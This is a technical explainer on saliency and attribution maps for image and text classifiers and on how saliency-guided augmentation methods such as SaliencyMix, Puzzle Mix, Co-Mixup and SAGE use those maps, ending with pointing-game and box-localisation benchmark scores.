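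Newer variants mostly change the weights or merge several maps. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which masks the image with each enlarged feature map and weights that map by the score the classifier gives the masked image. Fusion-CAM gives more weight to the higher value where the two maps agree and to their average where they differ.

### A block or a point

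An input gradient has a value for every pixel, so its peak is a single pixel. CAM and Grad-CAM have one value for each cell of the last convolutional layer, so their peak is a block of pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, a cell of a 7 × 7 map is 32 pixels wide and covers 2% of the image, while a cell of a 14 × 14 map is 16 pixels wide and covers 0.5%.

Software usually enlarges the map to the size of the image and smooths it, which makes it look more precise than it is. The smoothed map peaks near the middle of the cell with the highest value, regardless of where in that cell the evidence was. A Grad-CAM map is no finer than the layer it comes from, although Dekdegue and colleagues describe the method as operating at the pixel level. The evidence may even come from outside the cell, because a unit in a late layer usually responds to a much larger part of the image than its cell covers.

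A coarse map is good enough for placing a large patch, but it can miss small or thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which Grad-CAM missed some bicycles, possibly because the frames were too thin for a 14 × 14 grid. A hare 10 pixels wide could sit in one corner of a 32-pixel cell, so the centre of the cell would fall outside the hare. On a 32-pixel CIFAR image, a network that shrinks its input by a factor of 32 would leave a single cell, which gives no information about position, but networks built for CIFAR usually shrink the image less.

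One remedy for a coarse map is to keep a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, which raised the map's resolution from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. After retraining, the network located objects better. Simply reading the map from an earlier layer works less well. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got progressively worse at earlier layers, which respond more to local patterns such as edges than to whole objects. They also tried multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, which gives a detailed map that still depends on the class. The product again peaks at a point, but the coarse map still limits which objects it can separate.

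### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods change the image and measure what happens to the output. The simplest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In score form, the map is

M_c(p) = S_c(x) − S_c(x with a square at position p)

In one of their pictures, covering a Pomeranian's face while leaving its ball visible sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the top prediction to "tennis ball". In another, the most active feature map in a late layer responded to people's faces, although the correct class depended on a dog. The second case matters for DeVries and Taylor's targeted version of Cutout, which used the most strongly activated feature map without checking which class it supported.

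The size of the square sets the map's resolution. A small square may hide too little of the object to change the score, while a large one covers the object at many positions, which blurs the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35.

RISE, introduced in *RISE* (2018), hides many parts at once. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the steps, the program makes a coarse grid, switches off each cell at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it slightly. It then multiplies the image by the mask and records the classifier's output f. With M_i for the mask's value at pixel i, the map is

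a_i = E[ f(x ⊙ M) · M_i ] / E[ M_i ]

where E is the average over the random masks. Apart from the blurring caused by the enlargement, a_i is the average output when pixel i is visible.

Suppose the output is 0.9 whenever the ox's head is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and that half of the masks show the head. The head gets a value of 0.9, and a patch of sky that doesn't affect the output gets 0.5. With 1,000 masks, chance moves the sky's value by only about 0.02 either way, which is too little to hide the peak at the head. Real differences are often much smaller, so RISE needs thousands of masks.

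Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the best mask instead of drawing masks at random. For a fixed share a of the image's area,

m_a = the smooth mask m of area a that maximises Φ(m ⊗ x)

Here Φ is the class score, and m ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. The mask must be smooth because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that fool the network. Each search takes 1,600 optimisation steps.

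These masks come closer than the other maps to showing what a cut-and-paste method needs, the region of a given size that holds the most evidence for the label. But their shapes are irregular, and CutMix pastes rectangles. They are also nearly binary, so they have no natural peak. To get one, Fong and colleagues added up masks of four different sizes and blurred the sum.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that divides the image into regions (64 in the paper's ImageNet tests) and searches for the best combination. A greedy search repeatedly adds the region that helps most, and needs 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes to rank all 64. TRACE, one of the paper's own methods, searches directly for the best set of a fixed size. It samples random sets, keeps the best ones and makes their regions more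 likely to be sampled in the next round.

All these methods replace the hidden pixels with something else, such as grey, black or a blur, and the choice can affect the result. For example, a black square hides little of a black ox. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions. The choices they list include what it means for a feature to be absent, what the image is compared with and which altered images count as similar to it.

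### Attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image, often 16 pixels wide, by a list of numbers called a token. A 224-pixel image then has 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. Many models add a class token, which gathers the information for the final prediction. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with the weights

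A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d )

Q and K are two learned transformations of the tokens, d is the length of each transformed token, and the softmax makes each row of A sum to 1. The attention map is the class token's row, arranged as a 14 × 14 grid. A layer has several such matrices, one for each attention head, and people often average them.

The forward pass produces the attention map without extra computation, but the map isn't specific to a class. The class token has the same attention weights whether we want to locate the ox or the barn. Attention also captures only part of a patch's influence. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this warning about an older type of language network, in which information could also bypass attention. In a transformer, tokens exchange information at every layer, so by the last layer the token for a patch of sky may hold information from elsewhere in the picture.

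*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme form of this. In several large models, about 2% of the tokens had norms (magnitudes) roughly ten times those of the others, and most of these tokens were in uninformative background. They held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did, and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models were reusing redundant patches as storage. On a 14 × 14 grid, 2% is only about four patches, but the class token can attend to them strongly. One such patch is enough to put the saliency peak in background such as sky.

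They trained the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. This removed the large norms from the patch tokens and made the attention maps smoother. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the large norms in existing models to a small set of neurons. They moved those neurons' high activations into an additional, untrained token, which had a similar effect without retraining. The map is cleaner with either method, but it still doesn't depend on the label.

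### The cost for a whole training set

Taking a minute to explain a single prediction does little harm, but a training method needs a map for every training image, and ImageNet has more than a million. The table assumes 224-pixel images and the settings described above.

| Map | Resolution | Passes through the network per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient, gradient times input, deconvolution, guided backpropagation | 224 × 224 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
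| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 224 × 224 | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 224 × 224 | 20–300 forward, 20–300 backward |
| CAM | 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 | 1 forward |
| Grad-CAM | 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
| Occlusion at 14 × 14 positions | 14 × 14 | 197 forward |
| RISE | 224 × 224, but smooth | thousands forward |
| Extremal perturbations, 4 areas | 224 × 224, but smooth | 6,400 forward, 6,400 backward |
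| Attention map, 16-pixel patches | 14 × 14 | 1 forward |

One epoch of training (one run through the training set) takes a forward and a backward pass for each image. If the classifier behind the maps is about as large as the model in training, computing input gradients for the whole set takes as much compute as one extra epoch. Integrated gradients takes the compute of 20 to 300 epochs, which can exceed that of the training run, and extremal perturbations take the compute of 6,400.

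Those figures apply when a finished classifier produces each map once and the program stores it. Maps from the model being trained go out of date as its weights change. Recomputing an input gradient every time an image comes up roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and the earliest maps come from a model that can barely recognize an ox.

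## How a saliency map is used to build training examples

Training methods differ in how much of the saliency map they use to build a picture and its label. SaliencyMix uses only the location of the saliency peak. Many other methods rank regions and use the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, so the order has to be right but the values don't. Puzzle Mix and SAGE use the value at every location, so a map with the right order but the wrong proportions leads them to produce a different picture.

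### SaliencyMix

Uddin and colleagues build each example from a source image and a target image:

1. Draw the patch area fraction r at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the saliency map of the source image.
3. Find the saliency peak.
4. Centre the patch on the peak. If it doesn't fit there, place it so that it still contains the peak.
5. Paste the patch onto the target image at the same coordinates.
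6. Give the source label the weight r and the target label the weight 1 − r.

Suppose the source shows a cat, the target shows a dog, both images are 224 pixels on a side, and r is 0.2, so the patch is about 100 pixels wide and high. Let the peak be at (60, 190), counting across from the left edge and down from the top. A centred patch would run from 10 to 110 across, which fits, and from 140 to 240 down, which is 16 pixels too far. Shifting it up by 16 pixels gives 124 to 224. The program copies that square from the cat picture to the same place in the dog picture, and the label becomes

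y(X) = 0.8 · y(dog) + 0.2 · y(cat)

CutMix would instead trim the patch to 100 × 84 pixels and lower the cat's weight to 16.7%. MMPretrain, an open-source library for image classification, makes this correction by default.

The peak affects where the patch comes from and where it goes, but not the label. The label is 20% "cat" whether the patch shows the cat's face, its tail or only a lamp.

The patch can also hide the labelled object in the target image. Suppose the dog is small and lies in the lower left corner, between 20 and 100 across and between 140 and 210 down. The patch covers it completely, but the label is still 80% dog. SaliencyMix can't avoid this because it never computes a saliency map of the target.

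Uddin and colleagues tried pasting a salient patch onto the corresponding place in the target, the target's most salient region or its least salient one. They also tried patches from around the source's least salient pixel. They argue that always covering the target's most salient region would hide the target object's most important feature, while always avoiding that region might never hide the object at all, and some hiding helps training. Pasting in the corresponding place gives a mixture of both, needs only one saliency map and had the lowest error in their tests.

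A wrong peak causes most of its harm when r is small, because a smaller patch has more room to move. At r = 0.2, the patch can move 124 pixels along each axis. At r = 0.8, it is 200 pixels wide and can move only 24. Half of all draws of r are above 0.5, where the patch can move at most 66 pixels.

Using a single point also reduces variety. The detector returns the same peak each time it processes a picture, so a given r always produces the same patch unless an ordinary flip or crop changes the picture first. Random CutMix patches would show the cat's face in one epoch and its back or paws in another.

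### Copying the highest-scoring cells

*Attentive CutMix* (Walawalkar, Shen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the rectangle with the highest-valued cells of a coarse grid. The method passes the source image through a pretrained network such as ResNet-50 and takes the 7 × 7 grid from its last feature layer. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224-pixel image. The method copies the blocks for the six highest cells to the same positions in the target and gives the source label a weight of 6/49, or 12.2%. Walawalkar and colleagues tried 1 to 15 cells and found that six worked best on average. They suggest that fewer cells hide too little of the target's subject and that more hide too much.

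The blocks don't have to touch, so they can follow a cat that lies diagonally across the picture, whereas a rectangle would also include a lot of carpet. A single misplaced cell also does less harm, because if one lands on a lamp, the other five may still show the cat. But several cells are often misplaced together. As the paper describes it, the selection uses the network's activations and not the label, so all six cells could fall on the barn in the photograph of an ox beside a barn.

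The weight is also the same for every image. Six cells may contain all of a distant cat, or only fur and one ear in a close-up, but the weight is 12.2% in both cases.

### Protecting salient regions

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *KeepAugment*, use the map to decide which parts of an image to leave alone. Their map is the input gradient of the labelled class's score, so it does depend on the label. The score of a region R is the sum of the map's values g inside it:

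I(R) = Σ g(i, j), over all pixels (i, j) in R

For Cutout, the program draws random squares until one scores below a threshold, then blanks out that square. For augmentations that change the whole picture, for example by distorting its colours or shape, the program draws squares until one scores above the threshold, then pastes that square's original pixels onto the altered picture. The label stays the same in both cases.

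Gong and colleagues set the threshold for each image at the 60th percentile of the scores of all squares of the same size in that image. Cutout may therefore blank any square in the lower 60%, and the paste-back step may use any square in the upper 40%. Finding an allowed square takes 1.7 draws on average for cutting and 2.5 for pasting.

Because the threshold is relative, 60% of the squares can be cut whatever the size of the ox. If the ox fills the frame, all of those squares show ox, but cutting there does little harm because plenty of ox remains. If the ox is tiny, the protected 40% includes a lot of meadow, which is also harmless. The rule fails when the map scores the barn higher than the ox, because the barn is then protected and Cutout can blank the ox.

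The amount of protection also varies between datasets. The squares are 16 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, where pasting one back restores a quarter of the image, and 40 pixels wide on ImageNet, where it restores only 3.2% of a 224-pixel image. If an ox fills half of an ImageNet picture, the square would restore only its muzzle or a bit of its flank.

Computing the map doubled the time for one epoch of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, from 19 to 38 seconds. Gong and colleagues reduced this to 24 seconds by computing the map on a half-size copy of the image, or to 23 seconds by computing it from an extra output after the network's first block. Accuracy hardly changed with either shortcut, which suggests that a rough ranking is enough here, since early layers respond mainly to local patterns.

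Protecting pixels from augmentation makes the training examples less varied, because those pixels can no longer change. *IPF-RDA* (2025) tries to keep the information that identifies the class without losing that variety.

### Hiding the highest or the lowest squares

KeepAugment steers Cutout away from the salient regions, but there is also a case for hiding them, because this could force the model to learn cues other than the ones it relies on most. That was one of the original reasons for Cutout.

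Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, compared blacking out high-saliency areas with blacking out low-saliency ones. They first trained a network without Cutout, then used it as a teacher to compute a saliency map for each training image. The program averages the map inside every possible square, collects the 10% of squares with the highest or lowest averages, and blacks out one of them at random. Always taking the most extreme square would make the copies less varied. Each original image stays in the training set along with four or eight altered copies, and the squares cover between 5% and 30% of the image.

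Their map comes from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies every activation by its own gradient instead of by the average gradient of its feature map. Take the two feature maps from the Grad-CAM example, [4, 1; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 1, 4], with gradients of 3, 1, 2, 2 and −1, −2, 0, −1. HiResCAM gives

[12, 1; 0, 0] + [0, 0; 0, −4] = [12, 1; 0, −4]

and [12, 1; 0, 0] after the ReLU, compared with [8, 2; 0, 0] for Grad-CAM. The peak is in the same cell, but it stands out more.

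The map explains the class the teacher predicts, which isn't always the label. If the teacher mistakes the ox photograph for a barn, the squares with the highest values are those that support "barn". Such mistakes should be uncommon, because the teacher has already trained on these images.

Other methods also differ in what they hide. *Relevance-driven Input Dropout* (2025) masks the parts of the input that the model currently relies on, which requires one extra backward pass. *Granular Ball Guided Masking* (2025) keeps the informative regions and masks the redundant ones.

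An error in the map has opposite effects depending on whether the most or least salient squares are hidden. Suppose the map for an image labelled "ox" peaks on the barn. Hiding the most salient squares removes some of the barn and leaves the ox, so the label fits the picture better. Hiding the least salient squares may remove the ox. If the map is right, hiding the most salient squares can remove the whole ox, especially when a square covers 30% of the image, which leaves a label that doesn't match the picture.

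Ebrahimi and colleagues worked mainly with images made from the bytes of malicious programs, and used CIFAR-100 for comparison. They point out that a highlighted region in a malware image may reflect padding or file layout. These images have no labelled object in the ordinary sense, so a saliency map can only show what the classifier uses.

### Crops for learning without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images. The program makes two altered views of each image, usually random crops, and adjusts the network until it represents those two views similarly and views of other images differently. If one crop shows the ox and the other shows the barn, the network learns to represent the ox and the barn similarly.

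*CASTing Your Model* (2020) reduces this problem by drawing only crops that overlap the salient part of the image. *Exploring Localization for Self-supervised Fine-grained Contrastive Learning* (2021) uses a saliency detector to find the box with the highest average saliency, then crops a random patch inside it and varies the background.

Other methods get the map from the network being trained. *Crafting Better Contrastive Views for Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) uses the network's features to roughly locate the object, and draws fewer crops from the middle of that area so that the two views overlap less. *Saliency Guided Contrastive Learning on Scene Images* (2023) builds its map from similarities between the learned features. It targets scenes with many objects, where two random crops are less likely to show the same one.

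A saliency map can also help create non-matching examples. *Masking Improves Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for ConvNets, and Saliency Tells You Where* (2023) treats a partly masked view as a match for the other view, which trains the network to recognise half-hidden objects. It also masks more of the salient content in a copy of the other view and uses this copy as a "hard negative", an example that looks similar but should get a different representation.

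Contrastive learning requires less of the map than SaliencyMix does, because the crops have no label that could be wrong. The map only has to place both crops on the same object. If both show the barn, they match, and the network learns something about barns. Requiring each crop to overlap a salient region doesn't guarantee a match, since the map may highlight both the ox and the barn, and one crop could then show the ox while the other shows the barn.

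### Spans of text

*SSMix* (Yoon, Kim and Park, 2021) applies the cut-and-paste idea to text. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *SSMix*, a token's saliency is the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to its embedding. The method replaces the least salient run of tokens in text A with the most salient run of the same length from text B.

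The weight of B's label is the run's share of the tokens in the new text. If the run is 2 tokens out of 10, the label is 80% A and 20% B. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the two weights relative to its formula.) By default the run is about a tenth as long as text A, and at least one token.

SSMix needs a saliency map of each text, which it uses to choose both what to remove and what to insert. SaliencyMix covers whatever is at the corresponding place in the other image. Text has no fixed coordinates, so SSMix can put the inserted run of words where the least salient run was.

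Counting tokens is a crude way to set the label, though. Two tokens such as "absolutely wonderful" can outweigh the rest of a mildly negative review, yet the label would be 80% negative. A short run can also lose its context. If text B is a negative review that calls a film "not wonderful" and the run is one token long, the program may insert only "wonderful" and count it as negative.

### Patches that return to the same image

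Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, avoid mixed labels by taking patches from an image and blending them back into the same image. The map is the spectral residual. The program draws two patches at random positions, one with half the width and height of the image and one with a quarter. It rescales the saliency values inside each patch to run from 0 to 1 and draws a threshold t between 0.5 and 1. It accepts the patch if

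(share of the patch's pixels with saliency above t) ≥ 1 − t

At t = 0.7, for example, at least 30% of the pixels must score above 0.7.

This salient-area ratio measures how saliency is spread within the patch, not how the patch compares with the rest of the image, because rescaling gives every patch a highest value of 1, even a patch of sky. A patch of grass can therefore pass while a patch that contains the saliency peak fails. If the values are spread evenly between the lowest and the highest, the share above t is 1 − t, and the patch just passes at any threshold. If a road sign fills 10% of the pixels, with values near 1, and everything else is near 0, the patch passes only when t is at least about 0.9, which happens in one draw out of five.

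The program then mixes a fractal pattern into each accepted patch at 20% strength, rotates the patch's salient pixels by up to 30 degrees and blurs the others. It enlarges the result to the size of the original image and blends the two in a random proportion. Islam and colleagues say the patches go into non-salient regions, but in their equations the enlarged patches cover the entire image.

The label stays the same because all the content comes from the same image. A patch of barn from the ox photograph does little harm if the original remains clearly visible. But the original's share of the blend is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it is below 10% in one picture out of ten. If the accepted patches in such a picture came from the barn, it mostly shows an enlarged barn but is still labelled "ox".

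InstructMixup, the successor to S²-FracMix, uses the same acceptance rule. Before training starts, a generative model edits the accepted patches, for example by changing their texture or lighting. Islam and colleagues keep an edited patch only if a separate pretrained classifier gives it the same class as the label. The spectral residual is computed without the label, so this check is the step that can reject a patch of the barn. The check can still fail, because a classifier that associates meadows with oxen could classify a patch of grass as an ox.

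### Puzzle Mix

Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, use the saliency values of both images to decide what to show at every position, and they allow pieces of the images to move. Neither image is the source or the target, so call them x₀ and x₁. The mixed image is

h(x₀, x₁) = (1 − z) ⊙ Π₀ᵀx₀ + z ⊙ Π₁ᵀx₁

The mask z gives the share of each region that comes from x₁, as a number between 0 and 1. Π₀ and Π₁ are transport plans, tables that record where each region of an image moves. The label weight of x₁ is the average of z.

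The saliency map s(x) is the size of the loss gradient, averaged over blocks to make a coarser grid. The program then looks for the mask and the transport plans that minimise

− ‖(1 − z) ⊙ Π₀ᵀs(x₀)‖₁ − ‖z ⊙ Π₁ᵀs(x₁)‖₁ + β Σ ψ(z_i, z_j) + γ Σ φ(z_i, z_j) − η Σ log p(z_i) + ξ Σ_k ⟨Π_k, C⟩

The first two terms add up the saliency that remains visible from each image, with a minus sign because more is better. The other terms keep the picture from turning into confetti:

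- ψ is (z_i − z_j)², which penalises neighbouring regions that have different mask values.
- φ penalises neighbouring regions whose visible contents differ sharply.
- p is a probability distribution that favours mask values near the intended label weight.
- C lists the distances between regions, so ⟨Π_k, C⟩ is the total distance that the pieces of image k move.

The constants β, γ, η and ξ set the strength of each term.

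For example, suppose each picture is a strip with two regions. The dog picture has saliency values of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and the cat picture has 0.7 and 0.3. Both animals are mostly on the left. If we ignore the smoothness terms and let each region show only one picture, the best mask without any movement shows the dog picture on the left and the cat picture on the right, which keeps a total saliency of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Swapping the cat picture's two regions moves the cat to the right and raises the total to 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. The swap moves two regions by one step each, which adds a penalty of 2ξ, so it is worthwhile if ξ is below 0.2.

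SaliencyMix would have pasted the cat over the dog in this example. Puzzle Mix can keep both because it uses a saliency map of each image and can move the pieces. But searching for the best arrangement takes a lot of computation, so the program finds the mask once with every piece in its original place, finds the movements for that mask, and then stops.

Kim and colleagues tested the mixed pictures on an 18-layer network trained without mixing. The network's loss against the mixed labels was lower for Puzzle Mix's pictures than for those of the other methods, and its top two classes matched the two labels more often. This is good evidence that the pictures contain what a classifier needs to recognise both classes, but weaker evidence that they contain both objects. A classifier may recognise an ox partly by the meadow around it, and mixing guided by the saliency map would then keep the meadow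 too.

### Co-Mixup

*Co-Mixup* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea from a pair of images to a whole batch. The program chooses which images to combine so that their salient regions are less likely to overlap, and it no longer moves pieces around.

For mixed image j and location k, the list z(j, k) gives the share of every image in the batch, and the shares add up to 1. The program minimises

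Σ_j Σ_k c_kᵀ z(j, k) + β Σ_j Σ_(k,k′) (1 − z(j, k)ᵀ z(j, k′)) + γ max{ τ, Σ_j Σ_(j′≠j) o_jᵀ A o_j′ } − η Σ_j Σ_k log p(z(j, k))

The list c_k holds the negative saliency of each input image at location k, so the first term again rewards visible saliency. The second term favours neighbouring locations that show the same image, and the last controls the mixing proportions. The new part is the term with γ. Here o_j is the sum of z(j, k) over all locations, which records how much of each input went into mixed image j. The matrix A is

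A = (1 − ω) I + ω A_c

I is the identity matrix, and its term in the penalty grows when two mixed images use the same input. Without such a penalty, every mixed image would be identical. A_c holds the distance between the saliency peaks of each pair of inputs, measured as steps across plus steps down. Its term grows when inputs with distant peaks go into different mixed images, which favours mixing those inputs together.

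For example, suppose the peaks are at (1, 3) for a dog, (5, 3) for a cat and (1, 4) for a hare. The dog's peak is 4 steps from the cat's and only 1 from the hare's, so the distance term favours combining the dog with the cat. Co-Mixup uses the full map to choose which parts of each image to show, but only the peak to choose partners, so a single noisy pixel could give an image the wrong partner even if the rest of its map is accurate.

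The penalty has no effect below a level set by the constant τ. Kim and colleagues added τ because the penalty was so strong that many images came out unmixed. Raising τ lets the program combine more inputs in each picture. The label again follows area, so a picture made of 50% dog image, 30% cat image and 20% hare image is labelled 50% dog, 30% cat and 20% hare.

### SAGE

Ma, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, use a simpler formula. They normalise and blur the two loss-gradient maps, giving s̃₁ and s̃₂, and compute a mixing ratio for each pixel:

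M = s̃₁ / (s̃₁ + s̃₂ + ζ)

x′ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

where ζ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the dog image has a saliency of 0.6 at some pixel and the cat image has 0.2, the new pixel is 75% dog image and 25% cat image. The result is a smooth blend with no cut edges.

The formula works badly when both animals are in the same place, so the program first shifts one image relative to the other. It looks for the shift that maximises the total saliency after blending,

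v = Σ [ M ⊙ s̃₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ s̃₂ ]

with s̃₂ and M recomputed for each shift. An image 32 pixels wide allows 63 × 63 = 3,969 shifts that leave some overlap. Ma and colleagues try a random 1% of them, or about 40, and report that this doesn't reduce accuracy.

To make a saliency map, SAGE runs an extra backward pass that computes the loss gradient for the pixels. The same pass can compute the gradient for the network's weights. SAGE combines these weight gradients with the ones from the mixed images, so the extra pass also contributes to training.

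SAGE depends on the proportions in the map more than the other methods do. Squaring every value would leave the peak and the order of the pixels unchanged, so SaliencyMix would cut the same patch. But in SAGE, 0.6 and 0.2 would become 0.36 and 0.04, which would change the 75% blend to 90%.

The label weight is the average of M over all pixels, including the background, and this can cause trouble. Suppose the dog and the cat each fill 5% of the blended picture and don't overlap. Each has a saliency of 0.6 in its own image, while the background values are 0.02 in the dog image and 0.01 in the cat image. Ignoring ζ, M is as follows:

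| Part of the picture | Share of pixels | M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 5% | 0.6 / 0.61 = 0.98 |
| Cat | 5% | 0.02 / 0.62 = 0.03 |
| Background | 90% | 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67 |

The average is 0.65, so the label is 65% dog and 35% cat, although the two animals are equally large and clear. Nearly all of the difference comes from the ratio between two tiny background values, which may be mostly noise.

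### What each method needs from the map

| Method | What it uses | How it sets the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaliencyMix | One point | Area of the patch |
| Attentive CutMix | Ranking of cells | Fixed at 6/49 for the source |
| KeepAugment | Ranking of squares | Unchanged |
| Cutout guided by HiResCAM | Ranking of squares | Unchanged |
| Saliency-guided contrastive crops | Salient region | No label |
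| SSMix | Ranking of spans | Share of tokens |
| S²-FracMix, InstructMixup | Spread of values inside each patch | Unchanged |
| Puzzle Mix | Full density | Average of the mask |
| Co-Mixup | Full density, plus one point per image | Average of the mask |
| SAGE | Full density | Average of the mask |

Some later methods instead set the label by how much saliency each image contributes to the mixed picture. In the two-region example for Puzzle Mix, the visible saliency was 0.9 for the dog and 0.7 for the cat, so the label would be 56% dog and 44% cat instead of half and half. This would help when a small patch, such as a cat's face, holds most of the evidence. But the label would then also depend on the map. If the map of the ox photograph peaks on the barn, a small patch of barn would add more "ox" to the label than its area alone would.

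## How often the saliency peak falls on the object

SaliencyMix cuts its patch around a single point, so it depends on that point lying on the object. Researchers have measured how often the peak of an attribution map falls on the object, using photographs in which people have marked the objects. A hit rate means little by itself, because always choosing the middle of the picture also hits many objects.

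### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, a test that counts a hit when the saliency peak lies inside the annotated object:

1. Take an image and a class that appears in it, such as "ox".
2. Compute the attribution map for that class.
3. Find the saliency peak.
4. Count a hit if the peak lies on any annotated ox, and a miss otherwise.

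After repeating this for every class in every image, they compute each class's accuracy,

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

and average it over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The class in step 2 comes from the annotations, so a classifier that would have mistaken the ox for a horse isn't penalized as long as its map for "ox" peaks in the right place. The map needs only one correct point and doesn't have to cover the whole object, which makes the test a good match for SaliencyMix.

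Zhang and colleagues also extended every annotated region by 15 pixels to make the comparison fairer to CAM, whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. The margin helps most with small objects. A 20-pixel square object becomes a 50-pixel square target with 6.25 times the area, while a 100-pixel square object becomes a target with only 1.69 times the area. The margin seems reasonable for SaliencyMix, because a patch 100 pixels wide still shows part of an ox if its centre is 15 pixels outside the animal.

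The test uses PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 4,952 test images with boxes around the objects, and COCO, which has about 40,000 images with outlines and 80 classes. A peak is more likely to count as a hit with a box than with an outline, because a box usually includes some background, such as the grass around an ox. For each class, Zhang and colleagues also report results on a difficult subset of images, where objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present.

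### The scores in 2019

Fong and colleagues reran the pointing game in 2019 with TorchRay, their software library of attribution methods. These are their results for VGG16, an older convolutional network.

| Map | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre baseline | 69.6% | 42.4% | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| Deconvolution | 67.5% | 44.2% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
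| Input gradient | 76.3% | 56.9% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9% | 53.0% | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 49.0% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 75.1% | 50.8% | 45.3% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 76.1% | 51.5% | 45.9% |

On VOC, pointing at the centre of every image scores 69.6%, which is better than deconvolution. The input gradient scores 76.3%, only 6.7 points above this centre baseline. The gradient closes 22% of the 30.4-point gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and Grad-CAM closes 56%. On COCO, the centre baseline drops to 27.8%, and even Grad-CAM misses nearly half the time.

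The methods that need far more computation have little advantage over Grad-CAM. Extremal perturbations take thousands of times as much computation, yet score only 1.4 points higher on VOC and 2.7 points lower on COCO. Switching to a newer network, the 50-layer ResNet-50, raises Grad-CAM's score to 90.4% on VOC but lowers the input gradient's to 72.3%.

Small differences between published scores deserve some caution. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues reported 75.5% for deconvolution on VOC with VGG16, 8 points higher than in the later table. They used an improved version of the method, and their score is within half a point of Fong and colleagues' score for guided backpropagation. The two papers may therefore have used the name "deconvolution" for different calculations.

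### Drawing a box from the map

A map's peak can fall on the object even when the map doesn't show the object's full extent. Zhang and colleagues' own method, excitation backpropagation, passes the class score backwards through the network. It divides each unit's share among the units below in proportion to their activation times their weight, ignoring negative weights. A contrastive version subtracts a map for "not an elephant", for example, from the map for "elephant". With GoogLeNet on VOC, this subtraction raised the pointing score from 79.3% to 85.1%. But when Zhang and colleagues drew boxes from the maps on ImageNet, the subtraction raised the share of wrong boxes from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of the object.

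Weakly supervised object localisation means finding objects with a model trained only on image-level labels. After CAM, researchers proposed several training methods to make maps cover the whole object, and reported large gains. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) retested five of these methods under equal conditions in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*.

Their main measure turns a map into a box. The program rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a threshold τ and draws the tightest box around the largest connected piece. The box is correct if its IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.5. Choe and colleagues compute the share of correct boxes at every threshold and report the highest, which they call MaxBoxAcc:

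MaxBoxAcc = max over τ of (correct boxes at τ / number of images)

For OpenImages, which has outlines, the measure is pixel average precision (PxAP). Precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the program selects. PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as τ varies. Both measures use the map for the correct class, as the pointing game does.

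The table gives averages over three network designs. CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

| Method | ImageNet, MaxBoxAcc | CUB, MaxBoxAcc | OpenImages, PxAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre baseline | 52.5% | 59.7% | 45.8% |
| CAM | 63.5% | 68.8% | 59.1% |
| Best of the five later methods | 63.8% | 70.8% | 59.5% |
| Network trained on a few annotated images | 66.3% | 92.0% | 68.7% |

The figures in the third row come from more than one method. Averaged over the three datasets, the best of the five methods beat CAM by 0.2 points and the worst scored 1.1 points below it. CutMix, which was included because its developers had also presented it as a way to train classifiers that locate objects better, beat CAM by 0.1 points.

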